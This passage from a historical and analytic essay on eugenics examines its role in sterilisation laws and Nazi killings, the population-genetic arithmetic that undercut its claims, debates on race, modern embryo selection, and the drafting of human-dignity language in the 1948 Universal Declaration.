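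Congress might well have restricted immigration without the eugenicists. It had excluded Chinese labourers in 1882, when Galton still had few followers, and trade unions wanted fewer competitors for jobs. In 1983 the psychologists Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein searched more than 600 pages of debate on the act and found only one mention of intelligence tests. Eugenicists made the discrimination look scientific and helped to choose the formula, but the wish to keep these people out was older and much more widespread than eugenics.

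### The killing of disabled people in Germany

In October 1939 Hitler authorised selected doctors to kill incurable patients, and backdated the order to 1 September, the day he invaded Poland. Asylums filled in a form on each patient's diagnosis, length of stay and ability to work. Three medical assessors read the forms, usually without seeing the patient, and marked a plus sign for death. Staff then took the victims by bus to one of six killing centres and gassed them.

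The organisers' statistics record 70,273 deaths by August 1941. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation until the end of the war, and historians estimate that between 200,000 and 300,000 people died in Germany and the occupied countries. Many of the gassing staff later worked at the Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka death camps.

Sterilisation had an intelligible eugenic purpose, even if it was wrong. Killing had much less of one, because most of the victims were already confined and many could not have had children. The questions about work suggest a financial motive, as does the organisers' calculation that the 70,273 deaths would save about 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years.

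### Did Darwinism lead to Nazism?

The historian Richard Weikart argued in *From Darwin to Hitler* (2004) that Darwinism helped to persuade influential Germans that human lives differ in value, and that Hitler took up their ideas. He does not claim that Darwinism leads logically to the Holocaust. His best evidence is a series of writers who made this argument about the value of lives. Haeckel praised Spartan infanticide and later defended killing the incurably ill. In 1895 Alfred Ploetz, who founded the German eugenics movement, imagined a society whose doctors would give weak newborns a fatal dose of morphine. Hitler wrote in *Mein Kampf* that nature improves a species through struggle, and in an unpublished book of 1928 he too praised the Spartans for getting rid of weak children.

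Robert J. Richards, who had defended evolutionary ethics in 1986, replied in *Was Hitler a Darwinian?* (2013) that Hitler was not a Darwinian. *Mein Kampf* does not mention Darwin. Hitler thought races were fixed types that must stay pure, whereas Darwin thought all races share ancestors and species change. In his recorded table talk, Hitler doubted that humans had come from apes. He admired the racial theorist Houston Stewart Chamberlain, who rejected Darwin's theory. Under Nazi guidelines from 1935, libraries were to remove books that promoted "primitive Darwinism".

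Weikart can reasonably answer that Hitler did not have to name Darwin to use ideas that had become common, that Nazi schools taught evolution, and that human evolution is taken for granted in other parts of the table talk. But there is little evidence that Hitler was a Darwinian in the sense of believing in common descent and explaining new species by natural selection. He combined a vocabulary of struggle and selection with a belief in pure races that conflicts with Darwin's theory.

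Hitler's private beliefs matter less for the sterilisation law than for the murder of the Jews. Prussian health officials had drafted a voluntary sterilisation law in 1932, before he came to power, and the psychiatrist Ernst Rüdin and other eugenicists helped to shape and explain the compulsory law that followed. Eugenic theory directly influenced both groups, and several Nazi defendants at Nuremberg cited *Buck v. Bell*. Nazi propaganda against the Jews, by contrast, usually described a powerful enemy who was secretly winning. Fear that the weak would multiply does not explain this hatred, which is far older than Darwin and had led Martin Luther to urge the German princes in 1543 to burn synagogues.

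The killing of asylum patients in Germany had other causes too. Defeat in 1918 left many Germans willing to put the nation's recovery above the rights of its members. About 70,000 asylum patients had already died during the First World War, many from hunger, because patients came last when food was short. In 1920 the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche argued for killing patients whose lives they considered worthless, and Hoche calculated what their care cost the nation. The depression then reduced asylum budgets further. None of these causes required a theory of evolution, although such a theory could make the killing easier to defend.

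### What the records cannot show

Sterilisation records contain diagnoses, orders and dates, but almost nothing about what officials believed about human origins. According to the preamble to the Virginia act, "human experience" has demonstrated the importance of heredity, but the preamble contains no reference to evolution. Belief in heredity does not require belief in evolution, since farmers relied on heredity for thousands of years while believing that God created every species.

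In his first official reports, in 1910 and 1911, Priddy blamed bad heredity for the growing number of "defectives" and warned that the state could not afford to keep them all. When the Mallorys sued, he claimed instead to have been treating disease, but in his 1924 petition he returned to heredity and cost. The claim about disease looks like a legal excuse, but he used the other two arguments for so long that he probably believed them. Lombardo thinks Priddy's disapproval of the women's sexual behaviour mattered more to him than reducing the number of disabled people. The legislators may have believed what they heard about heredity, or only wanted a smaller budget.

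In 1926 Mississippi banned its public schools from teaching that humans descend from lower animals, and in 1928 it passed a sterilisation law. A state could therefore adopt eugenics while officially rejecting Darwin's account of human origins. Lawmakers who accepted evolution may still have been readier to sterilise people, but counting laws and operations cannot settle whether they were.

DeJarnette alluded to human descent from apes in a poem he attached to his publications, where he asked why society let certain people "breed back to the monkey's nest". But that descent gave him no reason to sterilise anyone, since he shared it.

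## The mathematics and study of heredity: which eugenic claims failed

A Virginia board could order sterilisation only if it expected the inmate to have "socially inadequate" children. That decision combines a prediction about children with a judgment about which children a society should want. Geneticists can test the prediction but not the judgment. Eugenicists in the early twentieth century relied mainly on four claims of fact:

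- "Feeble-mindedness" is a single inherited condition.
- Sterilising the people who have it will soon make it rare.
- National intelligence is falling because the least able people have the most children.
- Some races have inherited less ability than others.

They also relied on the value judgment that the state may try to improve the nation's heredity by preventing some people from having children.

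### How a recessive condition hides

People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent. Suppose a gene has a normal form, *A*, and a faulty form, *a*. A recessive condition, such as sickle-cell disease, affects only people with two faulty copies (*aa*). Carriers (*Aa*) are healthy but can pass their faulty copy to their children.

Let *q* be the proportion of all copies in the population that are faulty, and *p* = 1 − *q* the proportion that are normal. If people choose partners without regard to this gene, a child receives a faulty copy from the mother with probability *q*, and from the father with the same probability. The three kinds of children therefore appear in these proportions:

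*AA*: *p*²  *Aa*: 2*pq*  *aa*: *q*²

The carriers' share includes a factor of 2 because the faulty copy can come from either parent. In 1908 the English mathematician G. H. Hardy and the German doctor Wilhelm Weinberg independently showed that these proportions stay the same in a large population, as long as selection, migration and mutation do not change *q*.

If 1% of people have the condition, then *q*² = 0.01, so *q* = 0.1, and 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of people are carriers. A hundred people have 200 copies of the gene between them, 20 of them faulty. The one affected person has two faulty copies, and the 18 carriers have one each. So 90% of the faulty copies are in healthy people, to whom a law against the "feeble-minded" would not apply.

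If a government sterilises all affected people before they have children, only *AA* and *Aa* people become parents. The proportion of faulty copies in the next generation is then

*q*₁ = *pq* / (*p*² + 2*pq*) = *q* / (1 + *q*).

Inverting both sides gives 1/*q*₁ = 1/*q* + 1. Each generation of sterilisation adds 1 to 1/*q*, so after *n* generations

*q*ₙ = *q*₀ / (1 + *nq*₀).

Starting from 1%, the formula gives these results.

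| Generations of sterilisation | Faulty copies (*q*) | People affected per 10,000 | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 0.091 | 83 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.077 | 59 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.050 | 25 | 75% |
| 22 | 0.031 | 10 | 90% |
| 90 | 0.010 | 1 | 99% |

At thirty years to a generation, the condition would take about 650 years to fall to one person in 1,000 and 2,700 years to fall to one in 10,000. It would never quite disappear, because mutation keeps producing new faulty copies of the gene.

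Dominant conditions, by contrast, usually have no healthy carriers, because one faulty copy of the gene is enough to cause them. If a dominant condition always appeared before people had children, sterilising everyone who had it would leave only the cases caused by new mutations. How much sterilisation reduces a condition therefore depends on the condition, and eugenicists needed to know which kind they were dealing with.

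### Punnett's 8,000 years and Fisher's 17%

In 1912 Charles Davenport, the American geneticist who founded the Eugenics Record Office, claimed that keeping "defectives" apart during their reproductive years would reduce their number to "practically nothing" after one generation. Diane Paul (2001), in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses*, cites this claim as typical of the early enthusiasm for Mendel's laws.

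According to *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025), the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett consulted Hardy and, in 1917, calculated how slowly a recessive condition would decline. It would take 22 generations to fall from one person in 100 to one in 1,000, another 68 to reach one in 10,000, and another 216 to reach one in 100,000. For feeble-mindedness, which he took to affect three in 1,000 Americans, he estimated that the whole reduction would take about 8,000 years.

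Critics of sterilisation were delighted, but Punnett still supported eugenics. He had once written that education is to man "what manure is to the pea", meaning that it benefits individuals but not their offspring. According to *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026), he concluded from his own figures that eugenicists should find the healthy carriers and restrict their reproduction too.

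The statistician Ronald Fisher answered Punnett in 1924. Using Punnett's assumptions, he pointed out that the number of affected people would fall by 17.4% in the first generation and by more than 40% in three, as the table above also shows. Punnett had asked how long it would take to eliminate the condition, while Fisher asked how much good a government could do soon. Both calculations were correct, but Fisher's question was more sensible for a eugenicist, who did not need to eliminate every case.

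But the 17.4% depends heavily on how common the condition is at the start. If three people in 1,000 have it, the number falls by only 10% in the first generation, and if one in 10,000 has it, by 2%. Fisher also argued that Punnett was wrong to assume random mating, since feeble-minded people tended to marry each other. Such marriages would help the eugenicists' case. If 1% of people are affected but only 5% of the gene copies are faulty, because faulty copies pair up more often than by chance, affected people carry a fifth of the faulty copies instead of a tenth.

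Britain's Eugenics Society distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's article during its campaign to legalise voluntary sterilisation. A doctor told a Bristol medical society, in *The Duty of Medicine to the Race* (1929), that Fisher expected a fall of one-third in the first generation. This is almost double the famous figure, though the doctor may have been thinking of Fisher's argument about marriage.

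Doctors who ran institutions did not believe even the 17% figure. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold called it an "absurdity", because only about one in twenty of the people certified as mentally deficient had a parent who was also certified. Aylward and McGuire found that by the autumn of 1930, members of the Society's committee were afraid to mention the number, and they left it out of the next edition of their pamphlet.

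Tredgold's observation also tests the recessive theory. If *q* = 0.1, affected people carry a tenth of all the faulty copies. Each of an affected child's two copies therefore has a one in ten chance of coming from an affected parent, and the chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. So 19% of affected people should have at least one affected parent, and more if Fisher was right about marriage. Tredgold saw about 5%. Some affected parents had probably escaped certification. Many other affected people lived in institutions where they could not have children, but if that explains the shortfall, sterilisation could have prevented few births.

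### Goddard and the Kallikaks

Punnett took the idea that feeble-mindedness was recessive from the Harvard geneticist Edward East, who had taken it from the psychologist Henry Goddard. Fisher also used Goddard's data. The whole dispute over 8,000 years and 17% therefore relied on Goddard's research at a training school in Vineland, New Jersey.

Goddard's best-known book, *The Kallikak Family* (1912), traced the ancestors of one young woman at the school. He invented the surname from the Greek words for good and bad. According to Goddard, a soldier in the American Revolution had a son with a feeble-minded girl he met in a tavern, then went home and married a respectable woman. Goddard counted 480 descendants of the son and classed 143 as feeble-minded and 46 as normal. He counted 496 descendants of the marriage and judged almost all of them normal. He considered the comparison a natural experiment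 because both lines had the same father.

Goddard's Kallikak study was a very bad experiment. His assistant diagnosed people from a short visit, or from what neighbours remembered of long-dead ancestors, and she knew which line each person belonged to. Goddard could not classify 291 of the 480 descendants in the tavern girl's line. The two lines also differed in money, schooling and reputation, so even accurate diagnoses would not have separated heredity from upbringing. Genealogists have since found that the tavern girl's supposed son was the legitimate child of another couple with the same surname as the soldier, so the two lines did not share a father.

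Goddard's theory also conflicts with how he used the story. If feeble-mindedness is recessive, the soldier must have been a carrier to have a feeble-minded son. He would then have passed the faulty gene to about half the children of his respectable marriage, so the "good" family had it too.

In 1914 Goddard published pedigrees of 327 children at the school. *Feeble-mindedness* (1915), a review by the editor of the *Journal of Heredity*, called this "the most noteworthy by far" of the year's studies and said the pedigrees were complete enough for readers to draw their own conclusions. The pedigrees were not complete enough for that, because feeble-mindedness was not a medical condition with a clear boundary. The review defined it partly as being unable to perform one's duties in the station of life to which one is born. Whether a person fits that description depends on their duties and station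 as well as on the person.

Pedigree studies often had a statistical fault too, caused by how researchers found families. For example, a condition might not be hereditary and might strike 1% of children at random. If a researcher studies only three-child families in which at least one child has it, at least a third of the children in the study will have it, and the condition will seem to run in families. Paul describes how David Heron, a statistician at the Galton Laboratory in London, found this mistake in data from Davenport's colleagues.

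Heron published his attack in 1913, a year after the Kallikak book. The Legacies of Eugenics project's *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect* summarises his objection to the American rule that "weakness should marry strength". He pointed out that if mental defect were recessive, such marriages would produce healthy-looking carriers and hide the defect instead of removing it. Heron was a eugenicist who wanted eugenics to be based on better science.

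### What Penrose found at Colchester

Lionel Penrose, a doctor, began working at an institution in Colchester in 1931. He examined 1,280 patients one by one and investigated their families, rather than starting from a theory about a gene for feeble-mindedness. His results, published in 1938, showed that "mental deficiency" was a label for many conditions. Some patients had rare recessive disorders, some had suffered injuries or infections, and others were at the low end of the ordinary range of intelligence.

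Penrose showed in the 1930s that Down syndrome is more common among children of older mothers, and in 1959 researchers in Paris traced it to an extra chromosome. Nearly all children with Down syndrome have parents without it, so sterilising people with the syndrome would prevent almost no cases.

Phenylketonuria, or PKU, is a recessive condition. People with two faulty copies of the gene cannot break down phenylalanine, a substance found in most protein, and it builds up and damages the brain. If PKU affects one baby in 10,000, about 2% of people are carriers, and sterilising everyone with the condition would cut cases by 2% in a generation. But since the 1950s doctors have treated it with a diet low in phenylalanine, and babies who start the diet soon after birth usually develop normally. Eugenicists often assumed that inherited conditions could not be altered, and PKU is a clear counterexample.

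Punnett had wanted eugenic measures to target carriers of recessive defects. In his inaugural lecture as Galton Professor of Eugenics in London, Penrose (1946) estimated that about two people in three carry at least one serious recessive defect. Preventing all carriers from having children would therefore mean sterilising most of the population.

Penrose also liked to reverse eugenic arguments. In 1949 he told the Eugenics Society that the poor, with their large families, were biologically fitter than their social superiors, and that "the superiority of the infertile intellectuals is illusory". The same reasoning applies to the Celts whom Greg described as prolific.

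### Traits that many genes affect

Eugenicists could abandon single-gene explanations and still defend eugenics. Fisher showed in 1918 that many genes, each with a small effect, can produce a smooth range of differences, as in height. The psychiatrist Eliot Slater argued in *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics* (1948) that traits of this kind mattered most. He noted that disorders with simple inheritance seldom affect even one person in 5,000, so selection against them involves very few people.

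Breeders predict the effect of selection on such traits with the equation

*R* = *h*²*S*.

*S* is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. *R* is the resulting change in the next generation's average. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in a population that comes from the additive effects of genes, and ranges from 0 to 1.

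Suppose that a government prevents the lowest-scoring 2% of people from having children, and that heritability is 0.5. Removing the bottom 2% of a bell curve raises the average of those who remain by 0.049 standard deviations, so

*R* = 0.5 × 0.049 ≈ 0.025 standard deviations.

On an IQ scale this is less than 0.4 points per generation. The share of people below the old cut-off would fall from 2% to about 1.9%. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points per decade in several industrial countries during much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. Penrose wrote in 1949 that a slightly better environment in one generation "could easily swamp" any genetic effect of differences in family size.

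Strong selection would have a large effect under the same equation. If only the top 10% of people had children, *S* would be about 1.75 and *R* about 0.88 standard deviations, or 13 IQ points in one generation. Farmers get similar results with cattle. Galton was therefore right that selective breeding could change human abilities, provided heritability is anywhere near 0.5. But mild programmes achieve very little, and an effective one would have to stop nine people in ten from becoming parents.

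The heritability of a trait can change with the environment. If a country gave all its children equally good schools, schooling would account for less of the difference in their test scores, and the heritability of those scores would rise without any change in the children's genes. High heritability within a group also doesn't explain a difference between two groups. If a gardener plants seeds from one packet in two trays, one with good soil and one with poor soil, the plants within each tray will differ in height for genetic reasons, but the difference between the trays will come from the soil.

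### The decline that did not appear

In the 1930s many psychologists predicted that national intelligence would fall, because children from large families scored lower on tests than children from small ones. In 1932 researchers in Scotland tested almost every eleven-year-old in the country, about 87,000 children, and in 1947 they gave the same test to about 71,000 eleven-year-olds. The average score rose from 34.5 to 36.7 out of 76.

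Better food and schooling, or more practice with tests, could have hidden a small genetic decline, and there is some evidence of one. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that genetic variants associated with longer education had become slightly rarer in Iceland among people born between 1910 and 1990. The average genetic score based on these variants fell by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. So the eugenicists may have been right about the direction of the change, at least in Iceland, but nothing has happened on the scale they said justified emergency measures.

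### Geneticists who knew the arithmetic

In 1998 Diane Paul and the geneticist Hamish Spencer examined geneticists' writings and found that the Hardy–Weinberg principle had mostly not turned them against eugenics, although many textbooks say that it showed them sterilisation was futile and so ended their support. Punnett, East and Fisher all understood the arithmetic and remained eugenicists. The American geneticist Herbert Jennings did as much as anyone to explain to the public how slowly selection works against rare recessives, yet he wrote in 1931 that "every case saved is a gain".

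The dates also count against the textbook account. Hardy and Weinberg published in 1908 and Punnett in 1917, but Germany and the Scandinavian countries passed their sterilisation laws in the 1930s. Paul argues that in the 1920s most people who understood the principle took it as a reason to look for carriers, and that by the 1970s the principle seemed to prove that eugenics was pointless. "What changed were our values", she writes. She admits that her evidence comes from a few famous scientists, and that a discovery can take decades to influence policy. Even so, her examples show that a person could fully accept the mathematics and still support eugenics.

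Fisher, who understood heredity better than almost anyone of his time, is the clearest case. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (Bodmer et al., 2021) defends him by stressing that he wanted sterilisation to be voluntary, and he did insist on consent in the British campaign. But in 1948, when he already knew about the Nazi regime's crimes, he wrote a reference for Otmar von Verschuer, a geneticist who had worked with the regime. In it he said he was sure that the Nazis had sincerely wished to benefit the German "racial stock", especially by eliminating "manifest defectives".

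Left-wing geneticists rejected the class and race prejudice in eugenics but often kept its aim. In 1939 an American news service asked a group of them how the world's population could be improved genetically. The reply, drafted mainly by Hermann Muller and now usually known as the Geneticists' Manifesto, appeared in *Nature* that September with more than twenty signatures. It made these points:

1. Nobody can compare people's genetic worth while some grow up with far better opportunities than others.
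2. Race prejudice has no scientific basis and has to go.
3. Parents need economic security, medical care and good housing, and everyone needs access to birth control.
4. Under those conditions, people should consciously guide their own reproduction towards better health, intelligence and fellow feeling.

J. B. S. Haldane and Lancelot Hogben, two of the fiercest British critics of the Eugenics Society, signed the manifesto. Most of it resembled the views of Wallace, who had also wanted equality to come before selection. The signatories had corrected the factual errors of mainstream eugenics but did not conclude that improving heredity was the wrong goal.

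### Race and the UNESCO statements

In 1934 *The Times* quoted a Nazi official who defined a Jew as someone with more than 10% "Jewish blood". Genes pass from parent to child whole, not as percentages of blood, and no gene makes anyone Jewish. E. C. Richardson, a rabbit breeder and member of Britain's Genetical Society, wanted the society to correct such errors publicly. Haldane, its president, privately sympathised but feared that a protest would split the members. Aylward and colleagues found in the society's minute book that Richardson's proposal lost by ten votes to five.

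After the Second World War, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, asked experts to summarize what was known about race. The first panel, mostly social scientists, published its statement in 1950. The panel called race, in its everyday use, less a biological fact than a social myth, and said there was no proof of inborn mental differences between races. It also claimed that biology supports an ethic of universal brotherhood, because humans have an inborn drive to cooperate.

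Many geneticists and physical anthropologists objected, and UNESCO brought together a second panel that included more of them. Its 1951 statement dropped the claim about brotherhood and said more cautiously that available knowledge gave no basis for believing that human groups differ in their innate capacity for intellectual and emotional development. Fisher disagreed even with this. He thought there was a firm basis for believing that groups do differ in this capacity, because they differ in a very large number of genes.

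Fisher's inference is weak because two groups can differ in many genes without differing in a given ability. The differences may affect other traits or cancel each other out. But the second panel was right to remove the passage on brotherhood, which repeated Kropotkin's mistake of deriving a value from a fact about cooperation. Both panels also stated that equality before the law does not depend on people being equally gifted. Anyone who accepts that principle can read research on group differences without wondering whether people's rights depend on the findings.

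In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin measured how much people differ genetically within and between races, using data on 17 genes, mostly for blood groups and blood proteins, from populations all over the world. About 85% of the variation was between people within the same population, about 8% between populations of the same race, and only about 6% between races. Later work with far more genes has given similar results. These findings are hard to reconcile with the pure and separate racial types that Lapouge and Hitler believed in.

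In 2003 the statistician A. W. F. Edwards disputed Lewontin's conclusion that racial classification has almost no genetic significance. If a genetic variant has a frequency of 30% in one population and 70% in another, about 84% of its variation is within the populations, close to Lewontin's figure. Guessing someone's population from this variant alone is wrong 30% of the time, but with 21 independent variants like it, the error rate drops below 3%. Geneticists can therefore often work out where a person's ancestors came from, even though most variation lies within populations. But being able to sort people by ancestry does not show that any group has more ability than another, let alone that its members matter more.

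### Polygenic scores and embryo selection

Researchers can now estimate some of the genetic effects that Fisher had to treat as unknown. A polygenic score adds up thousands of small associations between genetic variants and a trait. In 2022, Aysu Okbay and colleagues reported that a score built with data from about three million people accounted for 12% to 16% of the differences in years of education among people of European ancestry. Such scores usually predict less well for people of other ancestries.

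Part of this success does not come from a child's own genes. Parents with variants associated with long schooling also tend to have more money and more books, so their children would do well even without inheriting the variants. Comparing siblings removes most of this problem, because they grow up in the same home and each inherits a random selection of their parents' variants. Between siblings, the association between the score and education is only a little over half as strong, while the association for height shrinks much less.

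The comparison between siblings is the one that matters to parents choosing among their own embryos. Their expected gain is roughly

gain = *i* × *r* × *s*,

where *i* is the expected lead of the highest of several random draws, in standard deviations, *r* is the correlation between score and trait among siblings, and *s* is the standard deviation of the trait within a family, about 11 points for IQ. With five embryos *i* is 1.16, and if *r* is 0.2, the gain is about 2.6 points. With ten embryos and an *r* of 0.3, it is about 5. Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten would gain about 2.5 points. They also checked the method on 28 large families with grown-up children, and the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven of them.

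Companies that sell embryo selection have been more optimistic. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that the American company Heliospect was offering couples a gain of more than six IQ points and charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos. In 2025 the American company Nucleus began offering comparisons of up to 20 embryos for about $6,000, with predictions for IQ and height as well as disease, and advertised with the slogan "Have your best baby". A gain of six points is possible in theory, but it requires a strongly predictive score and more healthy embryos than many patients have. Children whose parents chose them for intelligence are still very young, so nobody has compared the predictions with how they turned out. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 that clinics should not yet offer this testing.

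In April 2026 Aylward and colleagues called on genetics societies to oppose a contemporary revival of eugenics. Embryo selection is part of that revival under some definitions of eugenics but not others. Parents choose freely and nobody loses the right to have children, so it is very different from what happened to Carrie Buck. But a service that ranks embryos by predicted IQ relies on Galton's idea that some children are better to have than others.

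### The premise that geneticists could not test

Eugenicists made four factual claims. They said that feeble-mindedness was a single inherited condition, which was false, and that sterilisation could make it rare within a few generations, which it could not have done. They predicted that national intelligence would collapse, but it did not. They also claimed that some races were innately inferior, but their evidence was worthless. Geneticists and doctors established most of this, sometimes with tools that Fisher had invented to promote eugenics.

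No discovery about genes could have settled the claim of value. If feeble-mindedness had turned out to be a dominant condition that one generation of sterilisation would almost eliminate, a government would have known how to prevent it but would still have needed a reason to think it was entitled to operate on people without their consent. Darwin and Fisher disagreed about this question of value even though they held much the same belief about heredity. Darwin believed that helping the weak was bad for heredity but thought we should help them anyway, while Fisher campaigned for sterilisation.

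Refuting the claims about heredity did not always change the minds of people who supported sterilisation for other reasons. Paul notes that many advocates of sterilisation laws did not much care whether mental defect came from heredity or environment. They thought that institutions were expensive and that people with mental disabilities made bad parents, and neither opinion depended on genetics.

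This is also a reason not to rest the case against eugenics on its bad science. Vivian Buck made the honour roll, which shows that the experts who testified against her family were wrong. But if their error were the only objection to sterilising her mother, the operation would have been acceptable had Vivian been disabled.

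## The drafting record: human dignity after 1945 without a designer

Anyone who thinks it would have been wrong to sterilise Carrie Buck even if her daughter had been disabled must believe that people have a claim on others whatever their heredity. The United Nations General Assembly stated such a belief in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which it adopted on 10 December 1948. Article 1 begins, "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights." The records of the debate show that the delegates deliberately left out any reason for believing this.

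### The UNESCO inquiry

In 1947, while a UN commission was drafting the Declaration, UNESCO asked philosophers, scientists and public figures what human rights rest on. NYU GIAS's *The Long and Influential Life of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights* credits the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain with assembling the committee behind the inquiry, although the historian E. H. Carr chaired it. Their answers differed widely. Catholics appealed to natural law and Marxists to the conditions of each historical period. Gandhi wrote that his illiterate but wise mother had taught him that all rights come from duties well done.

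In his 1949 introduction to the published replies, Maritain recalled a meeting where someone was astonished that ideological enemies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they agreed, "but on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain thought his own justification was the only sound one, but he believed that people could accept the same practical principles for incompatible reasons, and that this was enough for a declaration.

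UNESCO's first director-general, the biologist Julian Huxley, had hoped for a shared philosophy. He was T. H. Huxley's grandson, a eugenicist and a signatory of the Geneticists' Manifesto. In a 1946 pamphlet he proposed that UNESCO adopt an "evolutionary humanism" that took its idea of progress from evolution, and that it study eugenics so that the unthinkable might at least become thinkable. UNESCO published the pamphlet only as his personal view. It could hardly have endorsed it, because its members included Catholics, communists and liberals, whose disagreement kept this new attempt to draw values from evolution out of official doctrine.

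The inquiry had less influence than its fame suggests. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, who examined the archives for a 2018 book, found that the replies came from a narrower group than later accounts implied. The commission drafting the Declaration declined to distribute UNESCO's report, but Maritain's idea still reached the drafters because a French delegate cited it at a decisive moment.

### How Article 1 lost its reasons

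Morsink's *The Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, the standard history of the drafting, attributes the Declaration to a shared revulsion at the Holocaust. Article 1 changed several times in sixteen months.

| Stage | Who is equal | What the text adds about them |
|---|---|---|
| René Cassin's draft, June 1947 | "All men" | They are members of one family |
| Drafting committee, June 1947 | "All men" | They have reason and conscience |
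| Commission on Human Rights, December 1947 | "All men" | They have reason and conscience "by nature" |
| Commission on Human Rights, June 1948 | "All human beings" | The same |
| Brazil's amendment, October 1948 | "All human beings" | God created them in his image, and they have reason and conscience |
| Final text, December 1948 | "All human beings" | They have reason and conscience |

P. C. Chang, the Chinese delegate, thought that reason alone was too narrow and suggested adding the Confucian idea of *ren*, an awareness of other people as fellow human beings. The committee chose "conscience" as a rough translation. Hansa Mehta of India objected to "all men" because governments might take it to exclude women. But Morsink's later book, *Article by Article*, traces the exact phrase "All human beings" to a mistake in transmission.

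Roth (2023), in *P.C. Chang and Charles Malik*, describes Chang and the Lebanese delegate Charles Malik as the only philosophers among the drafters. Malik was an Orthodox Christian who based human rights on God and natural law. Chang had studied under the American pragmatist John Dewey and was active in Christian associations as a student before he became an agnostic. He saw the Declaration as a means of moral education and feared that theological claims would alienate people from it. Roth compares his position to what the American philosopher John Rawls later called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons.

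In the autumn of 1948, the draft went to a committee of the General Assembly, which Malik chaired. The United Nations' *Recapitulation of amendments to article 1 of the draft Declaration* (1948) lists proposals from twelve countries. Brazil wanted to say that human beings were "Created in the image and likeness of God". Rachels thought Darwin had undermined this old basis for human worth. Belgium wanted to delete "by nature" because it thought the phrase would lead to long philosophical arguments.

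Chang supported Belgium. According to the United Nations' *Ninety-Sixth Meeting* (1948), he said that a declaration for the whole world could not and should not raise theological questions. He reminded the committee that the Chinese were a large part of humanity and had traditions unlike those of the Christian West. He said that Chinese ethics attached the greatest importance to good manners, but that he was not asking the committee to mention them and hoped others would show the same consideration. National History Day's *The Origin of Human Rights* quotes a later speech in which he added that believers could still find the idea of God in the article without the words "by nature", while people with other beliefs could accept it too.

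Malik's colleague Karim Azkoul gave the best argument for keeping "by nature". The United Nations' *Ninety-Ninth Meeting* (1948) reports his warning that if human beings had reason and conscience by chance, someone could claim that their right to freedom and equality was equally accidental. Azkoul did not mention Darwin, but many people who gave up belief in design had the same worry. The worry is mistaken because how people acquire something does not determine how firmly it belongs to them. A woman who inherits a house through an unlikely series of deaths owns it as securely as any other heir. Azkoul insisted that "by nature" did not refer to an outside power, so an evolutionist could have accepted most of what he said.

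Earlier in the same meeting, the French delegate Salomon Grumbach had told the committee that trying to agree on the origin of man was useless. He cited Maritain and recalled that agreement on practical rights had kept France's leaders united during the German occupation. Brazil withdrew its amendment soon after. Time magazine reported that the Soviet delegate had called the claim about creation "much disputed" in his country.

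The committee voted 26 to 4, with 9 abstentions, to delete "by nature". (Columbia University's *Article 1* gives 29 votes in favour, but the official record has 26.) The next morning Lebanon proposed "by their nature" instead and lost 16 to 6. The committee then approved Article 1 by 26 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. The Netherlands later gave up a similar attempt to put man's divine origin into the preamble.

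The committee did not settle an objection from Jamil Baroody of Saudi Arabia, who said it had never been true that all human beings have reason and conscience. If the drafters based dignity on those two capacities, some people with severe cognitive disabilities would not have it. But the article does not link dignity to reason and conscience with a "because", and the committee did not adopt Azkoul's suggested text, which linked them with "Since". Columbia University records that Chang proposed deleting the clause about reason and conscience, and that Malik defended it as a description of how humans differ from animals. The article therefore makes most sense as two separate claims, that every human being has dignity and that human beings in general can reason and ought to treat each other as brothers.

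"Dignity" still meant enough to worry some governments. The South African delegate, whose government had come to power that May with a programme of racial separation, questioned whether Article 1 should mention dignity at all. He said that dignity was a broader idea than a right and would follow automatically if states respected the basic rights. South Africa, Saudi Arabia, the Soviet Union and five other communist states abstained when the General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none.

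### What the new texts said about eugenics

Cassin told the committee that millions of people had died in the previous ten years because governments had flouted the principles of Article 1. The later articles reject some of what those governments did, but they address racial persecution more directly than the sterilisation of disabled people.

Article 16 gives men and women of full age the right to marry and found a family, "without any limitation due to race, nationality or religion". The Nazi ban on marriages between Jews and other Germans conflicts with this article, as does a Virginia law against interracial marriage that passed in the same session as the sterilisation act and survived until 1967. The list doesn't include "feeble-mindedness" or hereditary illness, but Carrie Buck could have appealed to the general right to found a family and to Article 2, which forbids distinctions "of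 any kind" in applying the Declaration. A government that wanted to sterilise her could still have replied that it was limiting the right for the general welfare, which Article 29 allows.

The drafters had seen a more explicit text, written by lawyers from the American republics and submitted to the UN by Chile. It extended the right to life to "incurables, imbeciles, and the insane", the kinds of people German doctors had recently killed. The final Article 3 covers them with the word "everyone". That is enough if readers take the word literally, but officials who killed or sterilised patients had usually begun by treating them as exceptions.

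The General Assembly had adopted the Genocide Convention one day before the Declaration. Its definition of genocide includes "measures intended to prevent births within the group", which fits compulsory sterilisation fairly closely. But the definition covers only national, ethnic, racial or religious groups, and only where the perpetrator intends to destroy the group in whole or in part. Most of those sterilised in Germany were Germans whom doctors had classed as hereditarily ill, so their treatment would not count as genocide, and neither would Carrie Buck's.

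Unlike the Convention, the Declaration also had no legal force. An Australian speaker said so in the United Nations General Assembly on the day it adopted the Declaration, and urged members to put the rights in it into practice. Several democracies went on sterilising people by force for decades. Governments closed the main gap in 2006 with the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which expressly gives disabled people an equal right to keep their fertility.

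### The German Basic Law

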